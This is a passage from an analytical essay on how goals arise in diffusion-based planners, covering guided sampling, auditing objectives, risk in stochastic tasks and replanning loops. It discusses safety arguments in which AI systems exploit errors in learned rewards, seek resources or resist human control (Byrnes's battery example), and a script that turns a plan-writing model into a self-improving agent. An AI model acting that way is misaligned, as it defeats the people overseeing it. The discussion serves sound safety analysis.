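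Smith also tells the two states apart by what happens when a person perceives that something isn't so. A belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire for it tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about. A hand-written J behaves like a desire. If a fallen shelf blocks the corridor, J still assigns 1 to a delivery by the corridor, while new recordings would lower the prior's estimate that such trips happen.

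Smith's test gives a different result when J is learned. Diffuser's guidance function for locomotion is a network that predicts how much reward a trajectory earns. Training corrects the network whenever its prediction differs from the recorded reward, so by Smith's test it is a belief about reward. It works as a desire only because the sampler adds its gradient to the plan. If an engineer subtracted the gradient instead, the same weights would steer the robot towards low reward. An audit of the weights alone therefore omits whether the sampler adds or subtracts the gradient, as well as the decision about what to reward.

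LeCun's proposed cost module separates the intrinsic cost, which stays fixed, from the critic, which changes with experience. In planners like Diffuser, one learned network often fills both roles.

### Hand-written and learned objectives

A hand-written objective for the warehouse might be

J(τ) = −d(τ) − λ·n(τ)

where d(τ) is the distance in metres between the robot's last position and the delivery point, n(τ) is the number of moments at which the robot comes within a metre of a shelf, and λ sets how much each of those moments costs. Anyone who can read a formula can see that the robot should get close to the delivery point and keep away from shelves. A learned objective is a neural network that takes the same table of states and actions and returns a score, and its weights have no labels.

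Engineers choose the second kind because guidance acts at every noise level, which requires scoring drafts that are still mostly noise. In such a draft, the robot's position may jump through a wall and back between neighbouring moments. The formula above would return a number for it, but the number would reflect the noise. A useful score has to estimate how good the draft will be once the sampler has cleaned it up, so Janner and colleagues trained their return predictor on noisy trajectories.

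This estimate depends on the prior. Suppose a half-denoised draft clearly shows a delivery but not yet the route. Under the original prior, the corridor is 19 times as likely as the work area, so the expected score of the finished plan is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05. In the warehouse with careless operators, where the corridor has a probability of 0.19 and the work area 0.10, the expected score of the same draft is about 1.34. The rule for scoring finished deliveries is the same in both warehouses, but a network trained to score noisy drafts would learn different values because the demonstrators behaved differently.

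Short plans create another need for learning. Generating a plan takes a lot of computation, so engineers often make it much shorter than the task. The sum of rewards within the plan then excludes any that come later. Foffano and colleagues illustrate this with two routes and a three-step plan. One route earns more within the three steps, but the other leads to a reward of 10 just after them, so guidance by summed reward favours the wrong route.

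Foffano and colleagues replace summed reward with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected total reward from following that policy from s. In the example, after four rounds of value updates, the first action of the short-sighted route has an advantage of −7, and every other action has an advantage of 0. The guidance now favours the route to the larger reward, although that reward is outside the plan.

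An advantage can be positive, so its exponential can exceed 1 and can't be the probability that a step was optimal. One of the two guidance methods instead uses 1/(1 + exp(−A)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The other keeps an exponential weighting. In simulated locomotion and reaching tasks, planners guided by advantage learned faster and ended with higher returns than planners guided by summed reward and several other methods, in some cases by a factor of two.

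The gain in performance comes with an objective that is harder to audit, because an advantage combines the reward with forecasts of how the world will respond and what the policy will do next. If the policy became worse at collecting the reward of 10, the advantage of heading towards it would fall, even if the reward stayed the same. An auditor who wants to know what the engineers asked for should start with the reward function from which the advantage was learned. What steers the robot can differ from what they asked for, so finding that out requires examining the learned network too.

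Training the return predictor on the same recordings as the prior adds a further weakness. Only one recording in a hundred crosses the work area, so both modules have little evidence about crossings. Although they are separate, they would probably be a poor check on each other because they would be wrong about the same routes.

### What an audit can establish

An audit of a hand-written objective can show which features affect the score, in which direction, and by how much. It can also prove that some things don't affect it. If J receives only positions, velocities and motor commands, the score can't depend on what the parcel contains or whose it is. Few statements about a neural network's behaviour are this certain, so being able to prove them is an advantage of a separate objective.

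The effect of the weights depends on the guidance strength α. Guided sampling uses the product αJ, where J is the objective, so scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2 at α = 5 produce the same behavior as scores of 0, 0, 5 and 10 at α = 1. An audit therefore has to cover α and anything that can change the weights while the robot is running.

LeCun's architecture has a component of this sort, the configurator. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* describes it as the only way people could change the agent's motivations. LeCun suggests keeping its influence simple, perhaps letting it set only the relative weights of several hard-coded drives, because this makes the agent easier to predict and control. Even then, an auditor who had only a list of the drives would not know how strongly each one applies at a given time.

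Auditors should also check whether a safety term is a cost or a constraint, because a large enough gain can outweigh a finite cost but cannot override a constraint. LeCun's slides show guardrail costs, although "subject to guardrails" sounds like a constraint. Suppose an engineer adds a guardrail that subtracts 4 from the score of the work-area route, leaving −2, and the robot almost never goes there. If a later change to the speed term raises that route's speed score from 2 to 6 and leaves the corridor's score unchanged, the total is 2 again and the robot crosses the work area in 88% of runs, even though the guardrail is still in the code with its original weight.

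Learned objectives need different methods. The sampler already computes ∇J, so engineers can log it at each step to see which entries in the plan the objective pushed and in which direction. They can also change one feature of a trajectory, such as its speed, and compare the scores. These tests show the direction and size of the objective's effect near the trajectories tested, but the network may respond quite differently elsewhere.

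Michaud, Gleave and Russell tried this kind of inspection in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), using methods that highlight the inputs to which a network's output is most sensitive. They found that learned reward functions often rely on incidental features of the training environment, and that existing interpretability methods often highlighted changes in reward that didn't matter. They suggested that reward functions may need interpretability methods of their own.

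An audit can also compare a learned objective with a trusted one. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed EPIC, a distance that compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy on either. EPIC treats them as equivalent if they differ only in ways that leave the best policy unchanged, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

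That is sensible for an agent that always takes the best action, but a guided sampler does not. Multiplying J by 5 at α = 1 raises the probability of the work-area route from 5% to 88%, even though the EPIC distance between J and 5J would be zero. For a diffusion planner, the comparison needs to include the guidance strength and, preferably, samples from the prior that the objective will steer.

Even a thorough inspection of J will not reveal the goals that the prior inherited from its demonstrators. If J is learned, the inspection will also reveal little about how J scores trajectories unlike those in the training data.

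### An objective that is right about speed

An objective can also be accurate in everything it measures and still be dangerous. The original J correctly counts the route through the work area as quicker, but it has no term for people, and at α = 5 the robot takes that route in 88% of runs. If people are in the work area during one run in ten, and the robot's choice doesn't depend on whether they are, it drives among them in about 9% of all runs.

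The auditor could reveal the omission by simulating the same crossing twice, once on an empty floor and once with a worker standing nearby. J would return 2 both times. But someone has to think of the worker before running the test. J doesn't depend on the day of the week either, and that isn't a defect. Whether an omission is a defect depends on what people care about, and J doesn't contain that information.

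An auditor who notices the problem still has to choose the size of the penalty carefully. Subtracting 1 from the work-area score makes it equal to the corridor score, so the robot no longer gains anything by crossing the work area. It still crosses in 4.9% of runs, almost five times as often as the recorded robots did, because strong guidance makes both kinds of delivery more common. Subtracting 2 lowers the rate to about 0.03%. The auditor couldn't calculate either rate from J alone, because both also depend on the prior.

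The penalty also applies to the work area wherever the staff are. If they spend a day counting stock in the corridor, leaving the work area empty, the penalty steers the robot towards them. The state in this example consists of four numbers for the robot's position and velocity, so no function of the trajectory can take account of where the staff are.

An engineer could add people's positions to the state, which means collecting new recordings and retraining the prior. Or a camera could supply J with their current positions, but then J would have to predict where they will be by the time the robot arrives, which is the prior's function. So even a goal as simple as keeping away from people can't be confined to the objective unless the prior already represents people.

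### Byrnes's objection to a fixed cost module

LeCun's intrinsic cost is meant to be immutable, partly to prevent an agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that making the module immutable doesn't help if nobody knows what to put in it. LeCun suggests drives such as hunger, pain avoidance and curiosity, and Byrnes thinks a capable AI could satisfy all of these more easily if people had less control over it. An AI with a drive to keep its battery charged, for example, has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to charge it.

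The 2022 paper also proposes social drives, such as a cost for seeing people in pain, but gives no method for building them. Byrnes devises one in which people rate each frame of video from the robot's cameras on questions such as whether a human nearby is in pain or is praising the robot. Engineers then combine the ratings into one score, train a network to predict it, freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

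Byrnes identifies two generalisation problems in this design. The frozen network has to score situations unlike the frames that people rated, and the critic has to predict the intrinsic cost of plans unlike anything the AI has tried. Both problems are worse than usual because the AI is searching for high scores. In his example, an AI finds that films of happy people score well and starts making its own, adjusting the texture of the images until the network gives them absurdly high scores. Similarly, a planner that searches widely will tend to find plans that the critic overrates.

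A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a learned objective equals the true score plus an error, and across the prior's plans the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independently of the true score. Guided sampling multiplies each plan's probability by exp(α × error) as well as by exp(α × true score). The average error among the sampled plans is then ασ². With σ = 0.5, the objective overrates the sampled plans by 0.25 on average at α = 1, and by 1.25 at α = 5. An auditor who tested the same objective on unguided samples would find an average error of zero.

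Freezing the network prevents the AI from changing it, but the network's errors remain and the search can keep finding them. Byrnes adds that even accurate scores would not be enough, because people strapped to beds and kept on a heroin drip might look happy and praise the machine that supplies it. This is the same problem as the one with J and the work area.

Byrnes argues that removing the troublesome drives may not work, because curiosity may be essential for an AI to learn at all, and ordinary goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an AI reasons to seek resources and avoid interference. LeCun still wants curiosity, and in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) he says that a system exploring without a known objective should try actions whose outcomes it can't predict with confidence, then correct its model. This is good scientific practice in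 a laboratory, but if a robot did it on a warehouse floor with people around, a guardrail would have to restrict which experiments it may run.

Others point out that people have hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues. Byrnes replies that most people also have social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to code them. He also anticipates the reply that LeCun's paper was an early vision and treated every component briefly. He thinks motivation deserves fuller treatment, because a mistake there could produce a capable system indifferent to human welfare.

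LeCun's low-level guardrails offer a more promising answer. A penalty for coming within a metre of a person is much narrower than empathy, and engineers can test it directly. They can write the distance rule by hand, so a search has no learned judgement of happiness to exploit. The robot still needs a learned perception system to detect people, and that system may fail to generalise, but detection is easier to test than empathy. Such guardrails suit a warehouse robot better than an AI that invents new technology, because nobody could list the harms of new technology in advance.

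A diffusion planner also differs from the system that Byrnes criticises because its prior favours plans that resemble the recordings, which keeps much of the search close to them when α is low. His most worrying cases also involve an AI far more capable than a delivery robot. But exploiting errors doesn't require much capability, since the older optimisers that Diffuser replaced already exploited errors in learned dynamics models. A learned objective is also a network with errors, and guided sampling is designed to follow its gradient.

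## Guided sampling: effects that belong to neither part

The sampler that combines the prior and the objective can produce plans that nobody would predict from inspecting either one alone, even when both are free of errors. Some of these plans are useful, but others are mistakes that more recordings or a stricter objective would not prevent.

### How a push on one entry moves the whole plan

Suppose an objective scores only where the robot ends up. Its gradient is zero in every column of the plan except the last, so the guidance at each noise level changes only the final position. At the next level, the denoising network receives a draft whose last column no longer fits its neighbours, and it adjusts the neighbouring columns to match. After enough rounds, the change spreads back to the start of the plan.

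A case simple enough to solve exactly shows the same effect. A robot on a line takes two random steps, each with mean 0 and variance 1, reaching position x₁ and then x₂. If J(τ) = x₂, guided sampling raises the mean of each position by α times its covariance with x₂. The covariance is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so at α = 3 the average plan passes through 3 and ends at 6. J doesn't depend on x₁ and the prior favours neither direction, so the steady movement to the right comes from multiplying the two.

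### Joining familiar segments

The same local adjustments let the sampler join pieces of different recordings, as when Diffuser made V-shaped paths out of straight ones. Suppose the warehouse recordings include trips from the solvent store to the loading dock and trips from the packing tables to a heat-sealing machine, and the two routes cross in the middle of the hall. No recording goes from the solvent store to the heat-sealing machine, so a model that reproduced the recorded distribution perfectly would give that trip zero probability, and no guidance strength could raise it. Diffuser can generate the trip because its convolutions are local and every short stretch of the new route resembles something in the recordings.

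Janner and colleagues count stitching as a strength because it produces useful routes that nobody demonstrated, but it can also produce dangerous ones. Both recorded trips were safe, and an objective that rewards reaching the heat-sealing machine may score arrivals accurately, but the plan that joins the trips takes solvent to a heater. Unguided samples can also switch routes at a crossing, so stitching doesn't depend on the objective, though guidance can turn an occasional switch into the robot's usual plan.

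### The same model inside a conventional optimiser

Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model with optimisers including MPPI (model predictive path integral control), and got results no better than random. *MODIP* (2026) describes MPPI as drawing a population of candidate action sequences, running each one through a dynamics model and scoring the predicted returns. MPPI then shifts its sampling towards the best candidates and repeats the process a few times. The test used simulated locomotion, where guided sampling did well, so they credit the coupling of modelling and planning rather than better open-loop predictions.

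The result is good evidence that a predictor and a score don't make a competent planner with just any search procedure. It is weak evidence for anything stronger, partly because Janner and colleagues report it in one sentence, without scores or settings. MPPI itself may also be partly responsible. In their maze experiments, MPPI had the true dynamics and still averaged only 16.2, against Diffuser's 119.5. The maze gives a reward only at the goal, which can be hundreds of steps away. Locomotion tasks give a reward at every step, so this explanation fits less well there.

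Another possible explanation is that MPPI uses Diffuser for predictions it wasn't trained to make. MPPI needs a prediction of what each unrecorded action sequence it tries would cause, but Diffuser learned which states and actions tend to occur together. If so, the failure shows how much a trajectory prior differs from a simulator.

These effects don't show where the planner's goals come from. A robot that flails because its optimiser and model are poorly matched hasn't acquired a different goal, so someone who holds the objective-only view can accept the result and still maintain that the goals come from J.

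### A gamble that both parts describe correctly

A robot choosing between two routes is a harder case for that view. The detour always works and scores 1. The shortcut goes through an automatic door that opens in time on one trip in ten. The robot scores 2 if the door opens and −10 if it hits the door, so the shortcut's average score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.8.

The prior assigns each option a probability of one half and gives the correct odds for the door. The objective J counts every payoff correctly. The sampler draws whole trajectories, including their outcomes, with probabilities proportional to p(τ)·exp(αJ(τ)) and without numerical error. The robot then executes the action in the sampled plan.

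At α = 1, the detour has a weight of e ≈ 2.72. The shortcut has a weight of 0.1 × e² + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.74, nearly all of it from trips on which the door opens. The robot therefore takes the shortcut in 0.74/3.46, or about 21%, of runs. At α = 5, the weights are about 148 for the detour and 2,203 for the shortcut.

| Guidance strength α | Chance of taking the shortcut | Mean payoff in sampled plans | Mean payoff when the robot acts |
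|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| 1 | 21% | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 94% | 1.9 | −8.2 |

Gentle guidance helps because it removes most of the plans that end in a collision. As guidance gets stronger, the plans keep looking better, but the robot eventually performs worse than it would with no guidance.

This happens because a plan contains the door's behaviour as well as the robot's. Weighting by exp(αJ) favours high-scoring trajectories whether the robot chose well or was lucky. At α = 1, the door opens in more than 99.99% of the sampled plans that use the shortcut. When the robot takes the planned action, the door still opens only one time in ten.

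The penalty for departing from the prior is 1/α times the divergence. Turning this luck from a one-in-ten chance into a near certainty adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the divergence, and so 2.3/α points to the penalty. A successful shortcut beats the detour by 1 point, so the gain exceeds the penalty when α is above about 2.3. The same rate of penalty applies to changing the door's behaviour as to changing the robot's.

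Raising the penalty for a collision from −10 to −1,000 doesn't help. The robot still takes the shortcut 94% of the time at α = 5, because plans that end in a collision already had almost no weight. A penalty on a route, like the one for the work area in the four-route example, works because it applies to every trajectory that uses the route, including those that don't end in a collision.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial on the framework behind guided sampling, derives this behaviour for tasks of any length. Exact inference values an action by the logarithm of an average of exponentials. With the guidance strength written in, that is

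(1/α) · log E[exp(αJ)]

One excellent outcome can dominate this average even when the likely outcomes are terrible. The formula gives the shortcut a value of −0.30 when α = 1 and 1.54 when α = 5, the latter exceeding the detour's value of 1. The tutorial attributes the error to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones.

Diffuser's experiments showed little sign of the problem. Janner and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, in which each action has only one outcome, so guidance cannot select for lucky outcomes.

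### Luck, hidden causes and sequence models

Two papers traced errors of this kind in modern sequence models. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied models such as Decision Transformer, which predict the action that goes with a desired return. An and Zhou note that diffusion planners can also condition on a target return. In the gambling task Paster and colleagues built, one action always pays 1, while another sometimes pays 1 but averages −2.5. Selecting the recordings that earned 1 removes every losing bet, so the rest look like expert play. A policy that imitates these recordings bets a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the selection removes the extra losing bets too.

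Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a policy reliably achieves the goal it is conditioned on if and only if learning that the goal was achieved gives no extra information about how the world responded to the actions. The goal "the robot took the detour" meets this condition, but "the robot earned 2" does not, because earning 2 implies that the door opened.

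*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a related delusion with a different cause. An expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's choices learns that opening a box is followed by a prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats its own pick as evidence of where the prize is, it predicts a prize with probability one, when the correct probability is one half. The correction is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about earlier hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues extend the point to goals, because choosing a goal to condition on is also an action and shouldn't count as evidence about the world.

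The delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe requires a hidden fact that influenced the demonstrator. The door gamble has no such fact, so treating the robot's action as an intervention would leave the sampler just as optimistic about the door. The example of the operators who crossed the work area only after checking that it was empty fits much better. The recordings would show safe crossings, but the robot's decision to cross would not make the area empty.

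The optimism also appears in Diffuser itself once a task involves uncertainty. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (Banerjee and Schneider, 2026) applied Diffuser to simulated robots that look for hidden targets with noisy sensors. A plan in this task includes what the robot will believe after each look. Diffuser's guided plans were based on the robot detecting the target right after the first action, so they didn't cover the search area properly.

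### Remedies

All the main remedies stop the objective from changing the odds of chance events. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* does this by holding the dynamics fixed and optimising only the policy, which replaces the average of exponentials over outcomes with an ordinary average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, recommends the same restriction. In the gamble, this restriction weights the shortcut by exp(−8.8α) and the detour by exp(α), so at α = 1 the robot takes the shortcut in about 0.006% of runs.

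Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, reaches that result differently, by assigning probabilities to whole policies according to their expected return. Tolpin tested the method on small problems such as grid worlds and Blackjack, which are much smaller than the problems a robot planner handles.

Banerjee and Schneider changed the diffusion planner so that it generates only actions, given the robot's current beliefs. A second network estimates the expected reward over possible target positions and sensor readings. Because the planner no longer generates observations, it can't include a lucky one in the plan. On an 8 × 8 grid with one target, it found the target with fewer measurements than either the greedy policy that had produced its training data or a shallow tree search, though each comparison used only ten trials.

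Paster and colleagues proposed ESPER for models that condition on returns. It trains a network to sort trajectories into clusters that carry no information about chance events, then conditions on each cluster's average return instead of a single trajectory's return. On a scale where 1 is the highest expected return any policy can achieve, ESPER raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling task and from 0.57 to 0.81 in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. It needs a reasonably accurate dynamics model, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings. Yang and Schuurmans (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, likewise separate what a policy controls from what it doesn't, and report much better results than Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

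Conditioning on success can be safe even without such a separation, if success is defined the right way. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. Russo proves that exact imitation of the successes never makes the policy worse. In the door example, the detour's payoff becomes 11/12 and the shortcut's average becomes 0.1, so one round of imitation cuts the shortcut from 50% of runs to about 10%, and a second round cuts it to about 1%. If success instead meant any original payoff above 1, only lucky shortcuts would qualify, and the robot would learn to always take the shortcut. Russo's method can be very slow, though. With two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, Russo calculates that one round closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

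Most of these methods need a way to tell choices from chance, which a trajectory prior doesn't automatically provide. Diffuser at least keeps actions in their own rows of the table, but a planner that generates only states has no separate record of what the robot chose. If such a plan shows the robot on the far side of the door, you can't separate the robot's decision to go there from the door's opening.

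### Is the sampler a form of search?

A search procedure generates candidates, evaluates them, and uses the evaluations to decide what to generate next or what to keep. An unguided sampler doesn't do this, because nothing evaluates its drafts. A guided sampler evaluates the gradient of J at each draft and moves the draft in the direction that increases J, while adding noise that shrinks from level to level. This resembles simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random moves and accepts bad ones less often as it runs.

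Many planners explicitly compare finished plans, so it matters less in practice that a single guided run never does. The planner in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs the guided process several times from the current state, keeps the plan with the highest predicted return and executes its first action. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) treats sampling candidate futures and selecting among them as the normal way diffusion planners act. A perfect sampler draws plans in proportion to their weights instead of looking for the best, but this can still be a form of search. Many search methods are random, and raising α concentrates the samples on the highest-scoring plans that the prior allows.

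Banerjee and Schneider's sampler replaces a tree search. For each decision on the 8 × 8 grid, it draws 100 sequences of ten actions, where the tree search runs 25,000 simulations to a depth of two. The tree search did better when travel costs counted, because it calculated true distances while the diffusion planner relied on a learned estimate. It is reasonable to call both methods search, since they do the same job, though with different strengths. But how much a sampler searches depends on the guidance strength α and the number of candidates. With weak guidance and one sample, the demonstrators made most of the choices.

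If the sampler searches, the view that agency lies only in the objective has a problem, because selecting actions is part of agency under the working definition, and J only scores them.

The gamble makes it hard to maintain that a search procedure is a tool, like a calculator, with no influence on what its user wants. The robot chooses between the detour and the shortcut as if it valued exp(αJ) instead of J, and at α = 5 that makes a win enormously valuable and all losses about equally unimportant. Someone who watched the robot, and assumed that it predicted the door correctly, would conclude that its designers didn't mind collisions, even though J penalizes them and the prior assigns them no value either way.

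### Errors of inference or a source of goals?

The best reply for the objective-only view is that the robot has a false belief about the door, not a taste for risk. A person who buys lottery tickets because they are sure of winning wants money just as other people do. Correcting the belief changes what they buy without changing what they want. Similarly, fixing the inference almost eliminates the shortcut while leaving J unchanged, so the objective was correct and the error was in how the sampler used it.

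Theoretical work supports this reply. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024) show in *What type of inference is planning?* that planning is a distinct kind of inference, and that the kinds earlier researchers used for it are adequate only when chance plays a small role. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) derive the correction term that turns ordinary inference into planning in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* Neither result requires a change to the reward. The reply seems right as an account of where the robot's ends come from.

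The robot needs a different target, because a more accurate sampler for the same optimistic target would take the shortcut in exactly 94% of runs at α = 5. Greater accuracy could even make matters worse. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, point out that exact guidance requires the logarithm of an average of exponentials, while commonly used return predictors learn a plain average. They blame this gap for pushing samples towards infeasible plans. But for a half-denoised draft that shows the shortcut and not yet the door, a well-trained predictor would give a score of −8.8, the correct mean, while the exact formula at α = 5 would give 1.54. Closing the gap would therefore make guidance more optimistic about that draft.

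Choosing that target also involves a judgement about risk. Averaging the payoffs is the standard choice, but a hospital might prefer a delivery robot that avoids rare disasters, even if its average payoff is lower. J gives the value of each outcome but doesn't settle how to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely collision. The people who design the inference rule decide that, whether or not they realise it. Anyone who audits the planner therefore has to check the rule, even if the objective-only view can call it a means and not an end. An auditor can find out how the rule treats risk by giving the planner a gamble with known odds and counting how often it bets as α rises. Reading J won't reveal this, and neither will benchmarks where every action has only one outcome.

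## Execution and replanning: where plans become actions

A sampled plan in which the automatic door opens in time can cause a collision only when something sends the planned commands to the wheels. In Diffuser, the replanning loop sends them. Much of the robot's seemingly purposeful behaviour depends on this loop, though it is easy to overlook in an argument about agency because it is short, has no learned weights and scores nothing.

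### Three uses of the same plan

Suppose the warehouse planner samples a 32-step plan for delivering via the corridor. Its owner can print the plan for a person to read. Alternatively, the robot can carry out all 32 motor commands without reading its sensors again, or it can carry out only the first, observe the result and sample a new plan. The prior, the objective and the guidance strength are the same in all three cases.

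A printed plan affects the world only through its reader, who may follow it, change it or throw it away. If a robot carries out the whole plan without replanning, the planner influences the world directly but can't correct mistakes. If a worn wheel pulls the robot 3 cm to the left at every step, it is 96 cm off course by the end of a 32-step plan, and in a corridor two metres wide it has hit the shelves. A robot that replans after every step starts each plan from its actual position. If the first step of each plan removes half of the current error, the error settles at 6 cm.

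Replanning also makes the robot persistent. If someone pushes it into a side aisle after ten steps, it finds a new route and still delivers the parcel, whereas a robot with a fixed plan carries out its remaining 22 commands from the wrong place. In a 2021 online exchange with Ngo, a fellow AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky observed that people get food in more than one environment, and took this as a sign that something in them searches for movements that end in food. The robot with a fixed plan doesn't adapt in this way, even though the same search produced its plan.

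Some of the persistence comes only from repeated planning, which makes any irreversible outcome more likely, whether or not anyone wanted it. In the four-route example at α = 1, a single plan ends in a delivery about 42% of the time. Suppose that after waiting or charging, the robot plans again with the same probabilities. It then delivers every parcel eventually, because a delivery ends the task and waiting doesn't. The chance of crossing the work area also rises, from 5% per plan to 12.5% per parcel. With α set to zero, the robot would have no objective to persist in, but it would still deliver eventually because a fifth of the recordings were deliveries.

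### A driving planner that replans continually

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents Diffusion Planner, which drives a simulated car. It jointly samples the next eight seconds of movement for the car and the nearest vehicles. Each plan gives positions and headings at intervals of a tenth of a second, which a conventional controller follows. The planner can produce about twenty plans a second, so if the car switches to each new plan as soon as it is ready, it carries out less than 1% of each one.

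Zheng and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving, with scores from 0 to 100. In one mode, the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does, and in the other they react to it. The results include a replay of the human driver's original driving, which amounts to executing a whole plan, usually a very good one, without feedback.

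| Test set | Human replay, others don't react | Human replay, others react | Planner, others don't react | Planner, others react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.53 | 80.32 | 89.87 | 82.80 |
| Test14 | 94.03 | 75.86 | 89.19 | 82.93 |
| Test14-hard | 85.96 | 68.80 | 75.99 | 69.22 |

When the other vehicles react, the replay loses 13 to 18 points and the planner only 6 to 7. That puts the planner ahead on all three test sets, though barely on the hard one. The comparison is rough because simulated drivers don't behave quite like the people in the recordings. A fairer test would execute the planner's own plans without feedback. Still, the result suggests that even an expert's plan performs much worse once other drivers respond to it.

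The replanning loop can't correct errors on its own; it also depends on the prior. During training, Zheng and colleagues shift the car's starting state at random and interpolate a feasible path back to the recorded one, so that the model learns to recover. Without this step, the Test14 score fell from 89.19 to 76.53. A prior trained only on cars that are already in the right place plans poorly for a car that isn't, however often the planner replans.

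The loop can also lead a planner to repeat its own earlier behavior. When the network received the car's current speed, acceleration and rate of turn, the score dropped to 78.65, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to shortcuts in learning. A likely shortcut is to continue the present motion. This predicts human drivers well, but in a loop the planner would be continuing motion that its own earlier plans produced.

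In these tests, the network receives the lanes of the car's intended route as an input, and the route isn't part of a guidance function. At one intersection, the car turned left when the network had these lanes, but samples generated without them turned left, turned right or went straight on. Zheng and colleagues demonstrate guidance functions for speed, comfort, collision avoidance and staying on the road in separate case studies. An audit of this planner's guidance function would therefore not reveal where the car is going.

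Zhang and colleagues report that replanning can also make driving jerky, because small changes in the scene can make successive plans disagree. In high-speed scenarios, only 61% of their Diffusion Planner runs met the comfort standard. Their own planner, which uses the car's recent path to guide each plan, met it in 97%. It also reduced average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by 18.9%. But when the planner gave the recent path too much weight, the car kept to its old motion and reacted slowly.

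### What removing the loop removes

LawZero's division of agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence helps to separate these effects. Fornasiere and colleagues treat each component as a matter of degree. A scale, which can only display a weight, has fewer affordances than a chess-playing robot, which can move pieces. Intelligence includes learning and memory as well as reasoning. Fornasiere and colleagues consider a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and they argue that removing any one substantially reduces the risk.

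Printing the plans instead of executing them removes almost all of the planner's affordances. It removes little of the intelligence because the weights and sampler are unchanged, although the planner no longer observes the results of its actions. It removes only part of the goal-directedness, since the guided sampler still favours plans with high scores but the planner no longer corrects course after a disturbance.

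J is identical in all three uses of the plan, so the differences between them can't come from J. This counts against the claim that the system's agency lies only in the objective. Yudkowsky made the related point that a cat's visual cortex probably doesn't search for ways to catch mice, but the whole cat does. He warned that someone could inspect every neuron for goal pursuit and fail to find it.

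The loop itself can supply a goal. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a predictive model easily becomes goal-directed through deployment scaffolding, the code people put around it. If the warehouse loop contains the instruction "repeat until the parcel is delivered", the robot will work towards delivery even with α at zero and no goal in J. An auditor should therefore read the loop, which is usually short, as well as the objective.

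### The argument that the danger lies in the search

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats affordances as necessary for dangerous agency, which suggests that a planner without a loop is fairly safe. Yudkowsky disagrees, at least for very capable planners. In their exchange, Ngo asked him about a system that makes much better plans than people can but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the system selects those plans, and why passing them through people would make them safe. He argued that if a system designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email.

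Ngo then described a planner that takes a goal and a real or imaginary situation and returns a plan. Yudkowsky granted that this might be noticeably less dangerous, but doubted that training would reliably produce a planner that cared only about hypothetical situations. The same planner would also become dangerous, without any internal change, if someone described the real world to it. The moderator, Nate Soares, pointed out that emitting a plan still differs from executing one. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that such a planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous kind.

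In a diffusion planner, executing an action is one step of the planning algorithm. Removing the loop of execution and replanning protects people only until somebody puts it back, which anyone with the prior and the sampler can do.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon's paraphrase of a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, before anyone has chosen or executed one. Wentworth expects most plans near the top to involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Human values are complicated, so few of those plans would happen to respect them. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would have to find a good plan in this list, and Wentworth thinks that is the hard part. He thinks people wrongly imagine that if they asked for 100 plans,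 about half would be reasonable.

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac tells a story about a language model with no wants and no memory. A user asks for a way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, then for a better way, and the model returns a short script. The script would prompt the model for ideas, then for code to implement each one, and run the code. The user reads the script but doesn't run it. If the user had, Veedrac argues, the programs could have grown into a self-improving system while the model stayed the same. On this account, great skill at general tasks makes dangerous plans available, and an agent only carries them out. That agent can be a crude script that keeps calling the model, and a replanning loop is a script of this kind.

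### The missing threshold

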